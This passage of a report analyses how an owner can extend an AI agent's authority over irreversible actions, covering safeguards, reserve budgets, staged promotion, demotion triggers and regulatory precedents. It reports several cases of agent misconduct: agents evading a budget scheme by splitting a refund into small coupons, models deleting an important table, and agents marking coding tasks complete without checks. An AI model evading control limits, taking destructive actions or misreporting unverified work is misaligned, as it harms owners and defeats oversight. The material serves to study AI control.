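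Waiting isn't always best. If the fraudster would cost the shop $200 during the month instead of $40, closing now would be worth $260, while waiting would still be worth $180. Waiting also gains nothing if no investigation is under way.

### Safeguards that replace evidence

When the record provides too little evidence, the owner can change the action so that granting authority requires less. The simplest change is often to delay when the action takes effect. The agent could schedule a closure for 30 days later and notify the customer immediately. If 90 percent of wrongly affected customers object in time, an error rate of at most 0.6 percent leaves at most 0.06 percent of closures both wrong and final. The shop would have to measure how many of these customers actually object in time, since some will never see the notice.

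*Builder, Defender, Breaker* notes that people can't approve each action when decisions have to be made faster than a competent person can review them. The owner must then either automate without that approval or not automate at all.

Recoverable deletion works for longer. The shop can deactivate an account and keep its data somewhere the agent can't reach, so that an employee can restore the account. This moves account closure from R4 to R3. But some customers will ask the shop to erase their data permanently, and those deletions must be final.

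Another safeguard is separate approval, which helps only if the approver checks the case and the approval still applies when the agent acts. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. The agent approves a claim for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The paper's software records the facts behind each approval and checks them again immediately before the action. When the same doubt arises about different actions, the software lets reversible work continue under observation but sends irreversible work to a person.

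In a replay of 42 scripted cases, the software identified 15 approvals that later events had invalidated. It held 14 of the actions and compensated for the other, which had already taken effect. If that action had been irreversible, compensation would have been impossible. The comparison system was designed never to recheck approvals, so the replay illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show that it outperforms other controls that check just before an action.

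The strictest safeguard is to require approval permanently. Jarmak requires it for irreversible actions with wide effects when a mistake would do more harm than the record can justify risking, and routine success never removes this "approval floor". Under her own policy, agents may restart services without asking but need fresh confirmation every time they delete a branch of code. Hsu and colleagues apply a similar rule to evidence. A deployment that fails any required safety condition can't receive their reliability profile, however good its average performance.

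Shu and Wei would give AI systems no authority over irreversible decisions, such as using force or shutting down critical infrastructure. They argue that an organisation can enforce this limit without proving that the system is always right. The argument is theoretical, with no data from real systems. They define irreversible decisions as those with a large expected cost of reversal, so someone still has to decide how large is too large, which is easy for weapons but much harder for a shop's customer accounts.

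### A budget for risky actions

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, combines several of these safeguards. The scheme sorts actions into seven classes and gives each a fixed fallback:

| Class of action | Fallback |
|---|---|
| Read data | Carry out the action |
| Add data | Carry out the action |
| Pay a sum up to a fixed cap | Carry out the action |
| Change existing data | Work out the change without applying it |
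| Destroy data | Log the proposal |
| Pay a sum above the cap | Draft the payment for a person to approve |
| Make a commitment to an outside party | Pass the request to a person |

For the last four classes, the software calculates a *reserve*, a cautious estimate of how much more the action could cost than its fallback. If the remaining budget covers the reserve, the action goes ahead and the software subtracts the reserve from the budget. Otherwise the fallback applies.

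Chen tested the scheme on a simulated customer-service desk with five scenarios, including a request to delete an account. The scheme weights actions by how much authority they involve, so the middle column is the share of that total the agent could use:

| Control | Authority released | Average loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Budget of 200 | 40% | $42 |
| Budget of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Budget of 700 | 77% | $147 |
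| Budget of 1,000 | 100% | $302 |
| Fixed cap only, no budget | 75% | $287 |

With a budget of 700, the agent had about as much authority as under the fixed cap and caused about half the loss.

Risk rose more abruptly in the database results. Chen replayed 360 recorded sequences of actions, and with a budget of 6,250 none of them destroyed data. At 6,500, 53 percent did, and the average loss rose from $227 to $947. This small increase in the budget produced a large increase in risk because most of the loss came from a single kind of action that only the larger budget allowed.

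The budget needed to release half of an agent's authority ranged from 289 for customer service to 6,457 for the database, a 22-fold difference. The database figure is uncertain because, according to another passage in the paper, the tested budgets never reached the halfway point.

Chen also ran three language models against a real database. In all 30 runs with a budget of 500, the scheme prevented the loss that the models caused without it. But deleting a table required a reserve of about 6,359, so these runs show only that the scheme blocks actions whose reserve exceeds the budget, not that the reserve was set at the right level. With a budget of 6,500, two of the models deleted an important table in all five of their runs, and the third did so in two of five.

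Agents could evade early versions of the scheme. A $500 refund needed a reserve of 675, but ten $50 coupons needed none because each was within the cap. Chen closed the gap by adding up payments to the same customer over a period, so the coupons also needed a reserve of 1.5 × ($500 − $50) = 675. A cap on single payments would leave the shop exposed in the same way, so it also needs a cap on the total. In another test, deleting a table through a general-purpose database tool required a reserve of only 230 instead of 1,000 until the software classified commands by what they did.

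The scheme formally guarantees that total losses will, with a chosen probability, stay within total reserves. This holds only if each reserve covers the losses from its own action often enough, which Chen has yet to verify on held-out data. Verifying this for a rare irreversible loss requires knowing how often the loss occurs, so the scheme still depends on a frequency that must be estimated from very few recorded cases.

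### The costs of refusing

Keeping people in charge of irreversible actions has drawbacks too, because people also make mistakes. If employees wrongly close 2 percent of the accounts they review and the agent would wrongly close 1 percent, leaving the decision to employees doubles the number of customers harmed. Showing such a difference takes roughly 620 cases, by the formula used earlier to compare driverless cars with human drivers. The shop could collect these cases in shadow operation if someone independently works out the right answer to each one.

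Hsu and colleagues also argue that an autonomous system that stops safely when it fails, and whose owner has tested this, may be safer than one that hands over to an inattentive person. Average error rates aren't enough to compare an agent with a person, because they don't show how much damage an error can do before someone notices. An employee who misreads the closure policy might close a few accounts in that time, while an agent with the same misunderstanding could close hundreds in minutes. A daily limit on closures would remove much of that difference.

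Refusing a legitimate request also does harm. Chen's customer-service simulation counts wrongful refusals as losses, because otherwise a system that blocked everything would look safest. Approvals also take time, so Waghmare and Sufi tested whether basing approval requests on how reversible an action is would reduce interruptions. Across 1,209 recorded runs without an attack, their method would have required 1,904 approvals, slightly more than the 1,895 required by a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes data. But it would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 attacks where they could identify one, compared with 18 under the simple rule. The improvement in attacks stopped came entirely from treating web browsing as a possible way to leak data.

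The owner can compare the cost of approval with the loss it prevents. Suppose each approval takes $2 of staff time and reviewers catch 80 percent of errors. With an error rate of at most 0.6 percent, review saves at most 0.006 × 0.8 = 0.48 percent of the amount at risk, so it costs more than it saves on actions that risk less than about $417. This leaves out harm that is hard to price, such as losing a customer's trust.

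Some irreversible actions are common enough that an agent's record can justify letting it take them alone. Nobody can recall an email, but a shop that sends 300,000 order confirmations a year could show within a year that its agent sends fewer than 1 in 100,000 to the wrong person, as long as the shop finds the errors. If a misdirected confirmation reveals little, that rate may be low enough to let the agent send them without approval. A company deletes a live database perhaps once, so it will never have such a record for that action, and permission has to depend on backups and approval.

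## Extending authority in stages

An owner who has too little evidence to grant full authority can grant part of it and decide about the rest after seeing the results. The shop might first let its agent propose refunds that nobody pays, then pay those an employee approves, and finally pay refunds on its own. Working in stages limits the harm from errors that don't appear in the agent's record. It also tests the agent under conditions that earlier testing left out, such as real payments or the absence of a reviewer.

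### What each stage can reveal

The trust levels that Larsen and Moghaddam attach to each skill form a sequence of four stages:

| Stage | What the agent does | What the owner can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | Proposes actions that never take effect | How often its proposals are wrong on current cases | What happens after it acts |
| Approval of each action | Acts once a person agrees | Whether its tools work and what its actions lead to | How it does without a reviewer |
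| Sampled review | Acts alone while a person checks some cases | Its error rate when working alone | Most individual errors |
| Later audit | Acts alone and answers for it afterwards | Slow harm and long-term trends | Errors, until after the damage |

During shadow operation, an employee still decides every refund, so even a very bad agent can only waste the shop's time. The owner also gets the agent's proposal for every case, including those an employee turns down.

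The easiest way to score a shadow run is to compare the agent's decisions with the employee's, but this doesn't show who was wrong when they disagree, and it misses mistakes they both make. Suppose they agree on 960 of 1,000 refunds. A second person reviews the 40 disagreements and finds the agent wrong in 10. That person also checks a random sample of 200 agreed refunds and finds no errors, but the error rate across all 960 could still be as high as 1.5 percent. Up to about 2.4 percent of the agent's 1,000 proposals may therefore have been wrong.

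Shadow operation is weakest for work with several steps. An agent might retry a bounced payment and pay the customer twice, but no payment ever bounces in shadow operation. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) survey AI systems that help keep online services running. They rank tests from replays of old incidents, through sandboxes and shadow operation, to a *canary*, a live trial limited to narrow and reversible actions. They argue that a claim about a system should never go beyond the highest of these levels at which the system has been tested.

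In the approval stage, the agent's proposals take effect once an employee approves them, but the employee's judgement is less independent because they see the agent's answer before deciding. If agreement rises from 96 to 99 percent when the shop moves from shadow to approval, the agent may not have improved. The shop can check by hiding the proposal in a random share of cases until the employee has worked out the refund.

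Sampled review is the first stage that measures the agent working alone, but most errors get through. If an employee checks a random 10 percent of refunds and notices 80 percent of the errors among them, each error has an 8 percent chance of discovery. On average, the agent will have made 12.5 errors by the time the employee finds the first one. A lower error rate spreads those errors over a longer time but doesn't reduce their number.

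Few published systems have evidence from the later stages. Of the 22 language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 only advised people and six could only investigate. The other two could change the systems they managed, within tight limits, but neither had a controlled comparison of outcomes in live operation. Narya, an older program, comes closer to having such evidence. It chose from a fixed set of responses to expected machine failures in Microsoft's cloud, and its developers ran nine experiments in live operation.

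### How a clean period supports a longer one

Staging assumes that a period without failures at one stage justifies some further operation. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how much in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. They had in mind driverless vehicles, whose required accident rates are too low to confirm before the vehicles are in wide use. They ask whether the next period is likely to pass without an accident, rather than whether the vehicles are safe enough for their whole service life.

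*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes the same argument about aircraft certification. An aircraft type may make 100 million flights or more, but it might make only about 1,000 test flights before certification. Those test flights can support confidence in the first six months with a small fleet. If those months pass safely, they support confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet.

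In a simplified case, the owner is 90 percent confident that a system never fails. If the owner is wrong, the system fails at a constant but unknown rate. Before the system has operated, the chance of a failure in the first period could be as high as 10 percent, since a faulty system might fail almost at once.

Now suppose a period passes without failure. Let *s* be the chance that a faulty system would have got through it. The two ways to see a clean period are:

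- the system never fails, with probability 0.9;
- the system is faulty but got through, with probability 0.1*s*.

The chance that the system is faulty is therefore 0.1*s*/(0.9 + 0.1*s*). If the next period is *k* times as long, a faulty system gets through it with probability *s*ᵏ, so the risk of at least one failure is

0.1*s*(1 − *s*ᵏ) / (0.9 + 0.1*s*).

The owner doesn't know *s*, so the cautious choice is the value that makes the risk highest. For a period of equal length, *k* is 1 and the worst value is *s* = √90 − 9, or about 0.487:

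0.1 × 0.487 × 0.513 / 0.949 ≈ 2.6%.

For a period ten times as long, the worst value is about 0.781. A system that fails at this rate has only an 8.4 percent chance of getting through the longer period, so the risk is

0.1 × 0.781 × 0.916 / 0.978 ≈ 7.3%.

Uncertainty about the failure rate can't raise these figures, because the risk is then a weighted average of the risks at each possible rate.

The worst case lies in the middle because a system that fails often would probably have failed already, while one that fails very rarely will probably get through the next period too. The same formula gives the limit for other lengths:

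| Length of next period, compared with the clean one | Highest risk of any failure |
|---:|---:|
| One tenth | 0.4% |
| Equal | 2.6% |
| Twice | 4.0% |
| 5 times | 6.0% |
| 10 times | 7.3% |
| 100 times | 9.5% |

For very long periods the limit returns to 10 percent, because almost any faulty system will eventually fail. Although staging doesn't change that, it makes the first failure more likely to happen while the system handles little work or small sums, and it gives the owner a chance to stop at that stage.

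### Growth uses up the margin

Bishop and colleagues use *confidence horizon* to mean the amount of further operation that a clean record supports at a chosen level of risk. They measure it in operation rather than calendar time, so a system reaches it sooner when it takes on more work.

In one of their examples, five vehicles run for 24 months without an accident, a total of 120 vehicle-months. With 92 percent prior confidence that the vehicles never fail and a 5 percent limit on risk, the horizon is five times the past operation, or 600 vehicle-months. Five vehicles would take ten years to reach it. If ten new vehicles enter service every month, the fleet reaches it in about 10 months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month afterwards extends that to 15.4 months.

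The horizon does not necessarily vanish as the fleet grows. Suppose vehicles enter service at a constant rate from the start and the horizon is *k* times past operation. In calendar time, the horizon is then √(*k* + 1) − 1 times the period so far. For *k* = 5, one clean year supports nearly another year and a half.

A shop owner can do a similar calculation with refunds. If a month of 500 refunds without an error justifies 500 more at an acceptable risk, the owner can run the agent for another month at the same volume or for about two weeks at twice the volume. After that, the owner should calculate again before letting the agent continue.

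### What the calculation assumes

The 2.6 and 7.3 percent figures hold only if the same system is used in the same way on the same mix of cases. Bishop and colleagues note that a summer of driving is a poor basis for predicting performance in winter, and that a single test vehicle can't sample all the regions where a later fleet will drive.

This assumption fits badly with promotion. Moving an agent from approval to sampled review removes the reviewer, so the next period differs from the last. The calculation works better for extending the current stage, for example from one month of sampled review to two. To move an agent to a new stage, the owner needs either a reason to think the change doesn't matter or a new record that starts small.

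Old evidence may still help after a change if the owner can justify a link between the two settings. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that moves from a setting where 14 percent of scenarios are adverse to one where 9 percent are. Based only on 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, the owner's confidence in the vehicle is 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it to about 89.9 percent. Further old scenarios add almost nothing, because the assumptions about how the settings are related limit how much old evidence can raise confidence.

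High prior confidence that a language model never fails is also implausible. Bishop and colleagues make the same point about complex driving software, and think such confidence is realistic only for simple, well-tested safety monitors in controlled places such as mines. The owner could hold a weaker belief, such as 90 percent confidence that the agent gets at most 1 refund in 10,000 wrong. After 500 clean refunds, the chance of an error in the next 500 could then be about 7.4 percent, compared with 2.6 percent if the owner were 90 percent confident that the agent never fails, because even a good agent makes occasional mistakes.

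Finally, the argument applies only to records without accidents. A single accident removes the support for further operation. Bishop and colleagues think this is right early on, when a sufficiently safe vehicle should not yet have had an accident. Later, even a safe fleet will have accidents, and the owner will need the methods for records with errors.

### Promotion schemes for AI agents

Several published schemes set rules for extending an agent's authority in stages. To judge a scheme, the owner can ask whether its score measures performance on the actions the promotion would permit, and whether anyone has tested the scheme outside a simulation.

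AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud business, describes four tiers. Every agent starts in the lowest, where it can only read and list, whatever its test results. A score from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions decides when it moves up:

| Component | Weight |
|---|---:|
| Accuracy | 25% |
| Safety, meaning that it respects boundaries and permitted tools | 20% |
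| Consistency | 20% |
| Compliance | 20% |
| Efficiency | 15% |

The top tier gives full access, with audits only afterwards. It covers scores of 91 and above, but an agent must hold at least 96 over the whole window to enter. Safety has its own minimum, which other scores can't make up for, but accuracy doesn't. If accuracy is the percentage of tasks done correctly, an agent with perfect marks for everything else could therefore get 16 percent of its tasks wrong and still qualify, since 0.25 × 84 + 75 = 96.

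The score also covers the agent as a whole rather than each class of action. An agent leaves the lowest tier based on its reading and listing, which are little evidence of how well it writes. Even 50 perfect actions of the right kind would be compatible with an error rate of 5.8 percent. And because the window keeps moving, a mediocre agent has many chances to produce a good run.

Promoting an agent removes some of the evidence used to judge it. When operators reject 30 percent of an agent's proposals, AWS caps the agent's safety score at 70. In the top tier, nobody reviews proposals beforehand, so there are no rejections to lower the score. The scheme partly makes up for this by planting cases with known correct behaviour in live traffic. AWS reports no results from operating the scheme.

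In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar (2026), two Intel engineers, propose five levels of authority for coding agents, from suggesting code to merging and releasing it unattended. Each grant of authority covers one class of task. An agent may return edits without approval of each step only if an independent check backs every claim that the work is complete, or the agent flags the claim as unverified. To release code unattended, an agent needs verified results on tasks with known answers, a signed record of where each piece of code came from, and automatic demotion if later results worsen.

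Unlike most such proposals, Khan and Kumar's *Soei* includes measurements of real work. In 45 sessions by one developer, they estimate that 23.4 percent of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended without any check after the last edit. Of the 322 tasks that the agent marked complete after editing, only 136, or 42 percent, had a check between the editing and the marking. They propose a target of 95 percent for letting agents build on each other's work.

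However, they measured the need for gates, not whether gates work. Their prototype detects whether a check ran but not whether it passed, so it counts a failed test as proof. The measure also depends on what counts as a check. An early version of their classifier labelled 42.1 percent of episodes unverified, and a later one labelled 25.1 percent because it recognised more ways of checking, such as running the edited script. An agent could therefore pass a fixed threshold because somebody improved the classifier, even if the agent's work stayed the same.

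Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, study how quickly authority should rise and fall. Their policy computes a readiness score from trust, stability and risk:

readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk.

The agent moves up one level, out of six, after three consecutive scores clearly above the boundary. It moves down immediately if its score drops by more than 0.10 in a single step. The comparison policy requires three consecutive scores before moving the agent up or down.

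In 100 simulated runs with a sudden decline lasting 20 steps, the fast policy left the agent with too much authority for 0.8 steps on average, compared with 9.8 for the slower one. When the same decline was spread over ten steps, the fast policy did worse, averaging 18.2 steps compared with 10.3. The fast policy demotes the agent based on the size of a drop, regardless of how low the score has fallen. A score that falls from 0.70 to 0.34, 0.09 at a time, never triggers a demotion, although the agent should by then be three levels lower.

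Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger that responds to a low score, but they haven't tested it. They didn't run a real agent, and their levels don't grant any permissions, so it isn't yet possible to ask whether the score is relevant to the authority granted. However, the weakness they found follows from the rule itself and would affect any owner who watches only for sudden change.

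Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, replaces levels of authority with a sliding weight. The organisation acts on a blend of the AI's recommendation and an established method's, and gives the AI more weight as evidence about its reliability improves. In synthetic tests, this did best when the AI was fragile, improving or good, while a simpler rule did best when the AI was persistently poor. Dixon also tested the approach by replaying historical market data. Blending suits questions such as how much of a fund to invest in shares, but not yes-or-no decisions such as whether a shop should close an account.

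### Airliners, driverless cars and prescriptions

Regulators have used staged authority for much longer than software companies, and aviation has the longest record. From 1953, American rules required twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes of an airport, at the speed they could fly on one engine. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to approve routes up to 120 minutes away in 1985, and up to 180 in 1988. It relied mainly on how often engines had shut down in flight. The limit was about 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for 120-minute routes and 0.02 for 180-minute routes, and airlines normally needed a year of experience before each step.

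The main danger is losing both engines far from land, which happens too rarely for its rate to be measured directly. Single-engine shutdowns are common enough to count, and their rate can be used to estimate that risk. At the stricter limit on shutdown rates, an aircraft that has lost one engine three hours from an airport has about a 6 in 100,000 chance of losing the other before it lands, if the failures are independent. Evidence from shorter routes is also a good guide to longer ones, because an engine runs much the same whether the nearest airport is one hour away or three. There is no similar assurance that an AI agent will behave the same way once it no longer has a reviewer.

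The weak point was the assumption that engines fail independently. In 2001, a fuel leak shut down both engines of an Air Transat Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, and the crew glided to a landing in the Azores. A low rate of single-engine shutdowns gave little information about a fault that could stop both engines.

Aviation later added a second route to approval. In 1995 the FAA approved the Boeing 777 for 180 minutes before it had carried any paying passengers, based on its design and a test programme that included 1,000 flight cycles with one aircraft. The FAA's 2007 rule accepts service experience, design and test evidence, or a combination. The service route normally requires 250,000 engine-hours across the world fleet. Five shutdowns in that time would meet the 180-minute limit exactly, but by the method used earlier for records with errors, the true rate could be 0.042 per 1,000 hours,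 about twice the limit. The regulator relies on design requirements and continued monitoring as well as the shutdown count. If an airline's 12-month shutdown rate exceeds a set value, it must look for common causes and report within 30 days.

California authorizes driverless cars in stages, from testing with a safety driver to testing without one to public deployment. Rules its Department of Motor Vehicles proposed in April 2025 would require a company to complete 50,000 test miles before moving up a stage, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. The department was still revising the draft in December 2025, so the rules now in force may differ.

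A 50,000-mile minimum can expose frequent faults and give regulators time to observe, but it is too low to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. Kalra and Paddock calculate that it would take 32 times as many miles without a crash just to show that the car's crash rate matches that of human drivers. The case for promotion therefore has to rest largely on other evidence.

California has also demoted a company. On 2 October 2023, another vehicle struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers, but not its permit to test with a safety driver, and said the company had misrepresented safety information. The three-week delay shows how much demotion depends on complete reports from the party that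 stands to lose authority.

Utah's pilot with the health company Doctronic allows an AI system to renew prescriptions. Politico reported in January 2026 that the pilot covered about 190 common medicines, excluded controlled substances, and required doctors to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. After that, the system could renew prescriptions in that class without prior review.

If all 250 were correct, the error rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent, or about 120 wrong renewals in 10,000. With one error among the 250, it could be 1.9 percent. Counting by class is better than pooling every drug, but risks can still differ within a class. If a medicine is unsafe for 1 patient in 1,000 because of a rare condition, there is only a 22 percent chance that the first 250 include such a patient.

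Doctronic also told the state that its treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent-care cases. But those plans respond to new symptoms, while renewing a prescription safely depends on noticing changes since the last one, such as in the patient's kidney function or other medicines. The 250 reviewed renewals are much closer to what the system is authorized to do.

### Stage size, triggers and delay

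To choose the size of a stage, the owner can start from the loss that could build up before anyone notices an error. If the agent takes *v* actions a day, errors surface after *D* days, the error rate is at most *p* and each error costs *L*, the expected loss by then is at most *v* × *D* × *p* × *L*. For a loss budget *B*, the daily volume should therefore be no more than

*v* = *B* / (*D* × *p* × *L*).

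Suppose the shop wants to let its agent pay refunds of up to $500 without approval. A shadow run of 59 correct cases puts the error rate at no more than 5 percent, and the owner can accept an expected loss of $3,000:

| How the shop finds errors | Delay | Refunds per day | Days to reach 299, plus the delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waits for complaints | 60 days | 2 | about 210 |
| Checks every refund within a week | 7 days | 17 | about 25 |

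The 299 clean refunds would lower the bound to 1 percent, which would allow about 85 refunds a day with weekly checks. Finding errors sooner allows a larger stage and shortens the wait for results. Checking also catches overpayments that customers don't report.

The formula limits the average loss, but a bad run could cost more. A daily cap on total payments protects against that. The delay matters differently when a mistake would be permanent, and some actions should keep their approval step at every stage.

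The owner should decide what will trigger a demotion before the stage begins. Suppose an employee checks 100 random refunds a week and the tolerable error rate is 1 percent. A rule that demotes the agent after four or more errors in a week would mistakenly demote an agent with a 1 percent error rate about once a year. If the error rate jumped to 5 percent, the rule would have a 74 percent chance of demoting the agent in any given week.

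The same rule is slow to detect a modest decline, taking about seven weeks on average at an error rate of 2 percent. A second trigger over a longer period helps. If the owner also demotes the agent after 21 or more errors in a quarter's 1,300 checks, the owner would catch an agent with a 2 percent error rate in about 86 percent of quarters, and would mistakenly demote one with a 1 percent error rate in about one quarter in 40. Both triggers compare the agent with a fixed limit, because comparing it with last week's result would repeat the weakness that Shihab and colleagues found.

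Waiting for errors to accumulate is too slow when the errors are serious, so one payment to a stranger's account might be enough to stop automatic refunds. Zhao and colleagues would also return a system to shadow operation when its unsupported actions increase or when the coverage of its monitoring data changes. The second trigger matters because the error count can also fall when a log stops recording.

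Demotion also requires people who can take the work back. If the agent handles 100 refunds a day and each takes three minutes to review, going back to approval takes five hours a day from staff who still know the returns policy. Larsen and Moghaddam recommend rehearsing the return to shadow operation before extending a pilot to a second department. A shop that has reassigned its refund staff may no longer have enough people to demote the agent, and it should find this out in a rehearsal, before a demotion is needed.

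## Recording the grounds and when they lapse

By the time a grant of authority comes up for renewal, the person who made it may have left and the agent may run on a different model. The next person to decide must find out which facts the grant depended on and whether they still hold. Counts and dates are easy to record, but the claim that past operations resemble future ones is harder to write in a form that a later reader can check.

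### A claim that someone else can test

A testable claim lists the respects in which old and new cases should match, gives the source of the figures for both, and says what would prove it wrong. For domestic refunds at the second business, the one that is half cross-border, the owner could write:

> Errors depend on the returns policy, the amount and the payment method. Our test cases include every payment method that appears in a random sample of last year's domestic requests. If more than 5 percent of next quarter's refunds use any other method, this claim has failed.

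A colleague who doubts this can draw 60 refunds at random next quarter. If more than 5 percent of all refunds use an unfamiliar method, the sample will contain at least one about 95 percent of the time, and the colleague can then draw a larger sample to estimate the share. The colleague can also dispute the list, for example by arguing that the language of the customer's message matters too.

### What established standards ask for

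Aviation authorities approve aircraft software mainly by examining how its developers built and tested it, under the standard DO-178C. A developer who can't fully document that work may offer *product service history* for some of the requirements. *Software Service History Handbook* (Ferrell and Ferrell, 2002) quotes the definition from the previous edition of the standard: a continuous period during which the software runs in a known environment and someone records successive failures. Ferrell and Ferrell advise developers who plan to use service history to explain their case in the certification plan and coordinate it with the authority's certification office.

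*Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience in Airborne Systems* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016) lists what developers are expected to show under DO-178C, including that the software stayed under version control throughout, that the method of counting flight hours or uses was accurate and complete, and that past use covered the relevant operating modes and combinations of inputs. Any code that was inactive in the past must stay inactive in the new setting.

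The standard puts no numbers on these criteria, so the developer and the authority agree on them case by case. Ferrell and Ferrell's *Software Service History Report* (2002) also found no guidance in the earlier edition on which elements of the two environments to compare. When Mutuel and colleagues turned the criteria into a series of questions, most paths through them led to rejecting the history.

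A European guideline for air traffic software, ED-153, does set minimum periods. For its second most demanding level, the minimum is a year (8,760 hours) of service without a failure, a figure based on engineering judgement. By the formula for clean records, a system that fails about once every four months on average could still have such a year. For the most demanding level, ED-153 doesn't accept service experience.

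DO-278A, the counterpart of DO-178C for ground systems, has a rule that is useful for agents too. If something kept certain abnormal inputs from reaching the software in the past, the developer must either show that the new use will also keep them out or test the software on them. At the shop, a web form may have rejected invalid order numbers before the agent saw them. If the second business takes requests by email, the agent will receive them for the first time.

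IEC 61508, a standard for industrial safety equipment, has a similar route for components that nobody has assessed against it. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) explains that a company may use a component it knows well if the component is "proven in use", or has a history of "prior use" under the related standard IEC 61511. According to the equipment maker Omron, the past conditions must be "the same as, or sufficiently close to" the new ones, and any difference requires analysis and testing. An IEC technical specification (2016) covers existing software, but only for the lower two of the standard's four safety levels.

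The company that uses the equipment is responsible for meeting the standard. Process Online's *Proven in prior use* adds that this company usually does the prior-use assessment itself, with little detailed guidance. Alternatively, a third party can assess the component's design.

Makers of automated vehicles describe an *operational design domain*, which the standard SAE J3016 defines as the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. ISO 34503 supplies a vocabulary for these conditions, grouped into scenery, environment (such as weather) and moving elements (such as traffic). The domain limits where the vehicle may drive itself, but it isn't evidence of how well the vehicle drives there. A domain that includes rain doesn't show whether rain fell during 1 percent or 30 percent of the test miles. The consortium that studied machine learning for EASA uses the domain earlier in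 development, to specify which data developers need to collect.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the data that developers use to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose, and to take account of the particular setting in which people will use it. The article sets no threshold for "sufficiently", but it does require developers to state their assumptions about what the data represent and to identify gaps. A shop's refund agent would normally not count as high-risk, and the article covers datasets rather than records of live operation, but the shop could still state its assumptions about what the agent's records represent and identify gaps in them.

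| Form | What has to be similar | Who makes the claim | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product service history | Function, environment, operating modes and inputs | The developer seeking approval | The aviation authority |
| Proven in use | Past and new conditions of use | Usually the company using the equipment | Often the same company |
| Operational design domain | Current conditions and the declared domain | The manufacturer | The vehicle while driving, and regulators that issue permits |
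| Article 10 | The data and the intended purpose and setting | The provider of the AI system | Often the provider, sometimes an outside body |

When a standard doesn't give a number for "sufficiently", the person making the claim has to supply one, and the check is weak if the same person also decides whether that number is good enough. It would be hard, though, to set one number that suited both a valve and an airliner.

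### What proposals for agents record

Shajari's test of whether evidence is applicable gives only a yes or a no. If the condition is that the shop has tested the currency, six past refunds in pounds meet it as fully as 6,000 would. Shajari also suggests requiring that evidence be representative, which would address this if someone could calculate how representative the evidence is.

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, describe an *operational envelope* with five parts:

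- the actions the agent may take;
- the subjects it may reason about;
- safety properties that must always hold;
- the regulations that apply;
- how independently it may act.

A certificate then ties one version of the agent to its test results and gives a verdict of approved, conditional or rejected.

The envelope does not cover how often each kind of case occurs. In Tuan and Sanyal's own experience at a Vietnamese bank, an agent running in shadow mode handled 27 new-customer cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. An envelope that lists "sanctions" as a permitted subject looks the same whether the tests included many accented names or none.

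Tuan and Sanyal measure coverage of regulations. Their method generates at least two test cases for each rule, one in which the agent should apply it and one in which it should detect a violation. In a pilot with 1,800 generated cases, their method covered 48.3 percent of 125 regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1 percent for a method that invents typical users. Their method's advantage over simply prompting a model for test cases was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Measuring coverage helps to find untested rules, but the share of tests an agent passes isn't an estimate of its accuracy in use, because the tests don't follow the mix of real cases.

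An organisation could also keep a simple register of what each agent may do, who is responsible for it and when the permission ends. That would make each decision to grant permission easy to find, but someone would still have to attach the accuracy counts that justify it.

### A record for the cross-border request

Here is a full record for the second business, with invented details. It uses the same 500 refunds as before and adds a small test on the second business's own cases.

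| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Actions requested | Pay refunds of up to $200 for the second business, in dollars, euros, pounds and yen, without prior approval |
| Present authority | Propose refunds for the first business; an employee approves each one |
| System | Agent version 3.2; an annex lists the exact model, instructions, tools, stored notes and payment provider |
| Dates | Refunds from 1 March to 30 June 2026, counted on 31 August so that errors had at least 60 days to surface |
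| Past operations | 480 domestic, 14 in euros, 6 in pounds, none in yen; no errors |
| Exclusions | 8 test orders by staff; 15 cases the agent passed to staff (6 of 486 domestic, 9 of 29 cross-border) |
| Judging outcomes | A second employee worked out each refund without seeing the agent's proposal, then compared it with the unedited proposal and the payment provider's statement |
| Extra test | 150 random domestic requests from the second business's past year, replayed under its own returns policy without corrections; no errors |
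| Target mix | 50% domestic, 25% euros, 15% pounds, 10% yen, from a random sample of 400 requests in the same year |
| Tolerable error rate | 2%, which the owner set before the count |
| Upper bound | 24% for the whole request; 2.0% for its domestic part |
| Untested conditions | Yen; bounced payments; real refunds without a reviewer; customers who know that nobody reviews |
| Assumptions | Next quarter's domestic requests resemble last year's; refunds go wrong independently; live payments work as they did for the 480 domestic refunds |
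| Dissent | J. Moss, payments: the agent gave up on 9 of 29 cross-border cases, so the 20 it finished were probably the easier ones |
| Decision | Domestic refunds only; euros and pounds still need approval, and the payment function rejects yen |
| Limits | 25 refunds a day; an employee checks every one within a week |
| Approver | R. Adler, owner, 7 September 2026 |
| Expiry | 6 December 2026, or earlier after a listed change; approval of each refund then returns |

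The record doesn't support the whole request, because the 24 percent bound is 12 times the tolerable rate. This bound treats the three currencies separately, unlike the 8.8 percent calculated earlier.

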